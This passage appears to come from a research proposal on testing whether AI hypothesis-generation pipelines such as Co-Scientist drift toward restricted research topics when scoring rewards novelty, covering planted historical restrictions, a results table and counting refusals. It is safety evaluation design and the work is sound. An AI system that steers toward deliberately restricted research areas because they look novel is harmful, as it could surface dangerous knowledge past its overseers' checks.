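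Some topics that are restricted today carry little technical danger, such as the conclusions that psychologists consider taboo. For the most dangerous areas, researchers can substitute past restrictions that have since been lifted, such as the halt on recombinant DNA research in 1974–75 or the secrecy around public-key cryptography before 1976. The model's training data must not include the outcome, so researchers would need a model trained only on older text, or results that stayed unpublished until after the model's training ended.

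Gottweis and colleagues tested whether Co-Scientist could rediscover hypotheses using 200 examples from biology preprints published after the model's training, with search results filtered to hide the answers. They also had a novelty judge score ideas that had already been published. The average score was 6.14 out of 10 without a search tool and 2.38 with one. No search could make that correction for ideas already explored in classified research.

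In a harmless case, Co-Scientist also arrived at an unpublished finding by microbiologists about how a type of mobile DNA spreads between bacterial species. The microbiologists gave it the question and minimal background, and within two days its top-ranked hypothesis matched their result. A generator can therefore produce an answer that is missing from the literature. The test doesn't measure drift, because the microbiologists chose the question.

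Researchers could also test the labelling by planting proposals from areas where restrictions have since been lifted. If specialists miss 5 of 20 planted proposals, they probably miss some real ones too, and the researchers should adjust their estimates.

### What each result would show

The researchers should fix the topic list, the weights and the main comparison before generating any proposals. Otherwise, with many topics and several weights, they could probably find an apparent bias by chance.

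| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Restricted proposals gain more than matched ones as the novelty weight rises | The novelty score favours deliberate gaps in particular |
| Both kinds gain equally | The novelty score favours thinly studied topics in general |
| Restricted proposals lead when feasibility and impact count, but tie when only novelty does | Feasibility and impact cause the bias |
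| Restricted proposals lose ground as the novelty weight rises | Published warnings make them look familiar |
| The share changes only when the generator also receives the weight | The request for novelty affects what the generator proposes, more than how the pipeline ranks it |
| Neither kind changes | The weight has little effect, or the test was too small |
| No restricted proposals appear | The rate is below a limit set by the sample size |

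If the novelty score boosts restricted and neglected topics equally, the pipeline still produces more restricted proposals than it would without the score. Its developer would need a way to catch them, but lowering the novelty weight would remove neglected topics at the same rate as restricted ones. If the feasibility and impact scores cause the bias toward restricted topics, lowering the novelty weight would not remove it.

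If neither kind changes, the researchers should confirm that the weight affected which proposals the pipeline kept, since a noisy or nearly constant novelty score could have had no influence. They should also count refusals separately. A pipeline that blocks 30 restricted proposals before scoring them has drifted just as often as one that lets all 30 through, but it has a working safeguard.

The researchers should also report announced and quiet restrictions separately, although the quiet group will be harder to fill.

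The explanation procedure could also be tested on the same pool, as an extra condition. If the procedure removes restricted proposals but keeps the matched ones, it can distinguish a deliberate gap from a neglected one. If it removes both at the same rate, it is only filtering out topics with few papers.
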